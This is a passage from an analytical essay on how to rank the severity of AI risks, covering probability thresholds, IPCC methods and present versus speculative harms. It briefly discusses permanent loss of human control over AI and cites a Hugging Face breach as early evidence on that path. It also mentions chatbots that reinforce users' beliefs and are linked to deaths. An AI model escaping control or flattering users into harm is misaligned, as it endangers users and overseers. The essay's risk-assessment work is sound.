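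Likelihood and magnitude are harder to distinguish for AI misalignment in general. Many experts spread their points over the middle and the top of the scale, which Saeri and colleagues interpret as uncertainty more about how large the harm will be than about whether it will happen. An expert who moves 10 points from "substantial" to "catastrophic" changes both the likelihood of a catastrophe and the expected magnitude of the harm. The two are fully separate only when the outcome is fixed in advance, as it is for extinction.

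Multiplying probability by deaths does not settle whether a risk of extinction is severe, because no one can tell a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 50,000 chance when the event has never happened. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction within a year means 1.6 million expected deaths, just above the lower end of the IPCC's threshold for a severe worldwide health risk. A 1 in 50,000 chance means 160,000 expected deaths, which is below the threshold.

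The rule for weighing missed risks against false alarms has the same weakness. If missing a risk is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, authors should list risks with a probability above 0.1%. The tournament estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, so they fall on both sides of that threshold.

The IPCC's definition offers a better solution, because a key risk only has to be *potentially* severe. Assessors could list a permanent loss of control as a key risk, state the conditions that would make it severe, and publish the full range of probability estimates without choosing one. To avoid listing every imaginable disaster, they could require an identifiable causal path, as OpenAI does, and some evidence for the steps along it. The Hugging Face breach is evidence for the early steps, but there is none yet for the last one, in which people fail to regain control, and assessors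 should state this in the entry.

### Whether one list favours present or speculative harms

Some critics fear that a single severity list would draw attention away from people AI is already harming. If the list ranks risks by possible deaths, extinction will always come first, however weak the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports sexual deepfakes, which disproportionately harm women and children, and severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. Few of these victims would benefit from research on superintelligence. Tucker and colleagues add that a focus on contested catastrophes can divert attention from companies' liability for what they have already done.

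The opposite worry is that a list based on evidence will favour harms that have already happened. Researchers can count deepfakes, but they have no data on a disaster that has never occurred. The Fifth Assessment left out some important risks because there was too little research on them, and an AI list could do the same. Such omissions would be most dangerous for irreversible harms, because conclusive evidence would arrive too late to prevent them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that published researchers disagree about whether to make catastrophe from superintelligence a research priority or to spend resources on other AI risks first.

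Both worries are justified, but the survey suggests a further bias toward sudden harms over gradual ones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for slow social and economic change. A successful attack on a power grid happens on a known date and causes deaths that can be counted, while the loss of entry-level jobs appears as small changes in employment statistics over several years. Job losses could therefore rank too low, even though they may already be happening.

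Asking the same experts a different question also changes the order. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. Still, a government that saw only the severity ranking would not learn that many experts considered overreliance a priority.

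Assessors could ask the same questions about every AI risk without combining the answers into a single ranking. O'Neill and colleagues asked their teams to record whether a set of severity conditions applied to the present, the middle of the century or its end. An AI list could similarly separate harms that are already severe, harms that could become severe with today's systems, and harms that would require much more capable systems. It could then include harms to people today without weighing them against hypothetical harms to billions.

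Someone would still have to decide how much money to spend on each group. The choice is easier where one measure helps with both. The panel and its critics agree that poor security contributed to the Hugging Face breach, so stricter isolation of AI agents during tests would make sense both to people who worry about careless companies and to those who worry about permanently losing control of AI.
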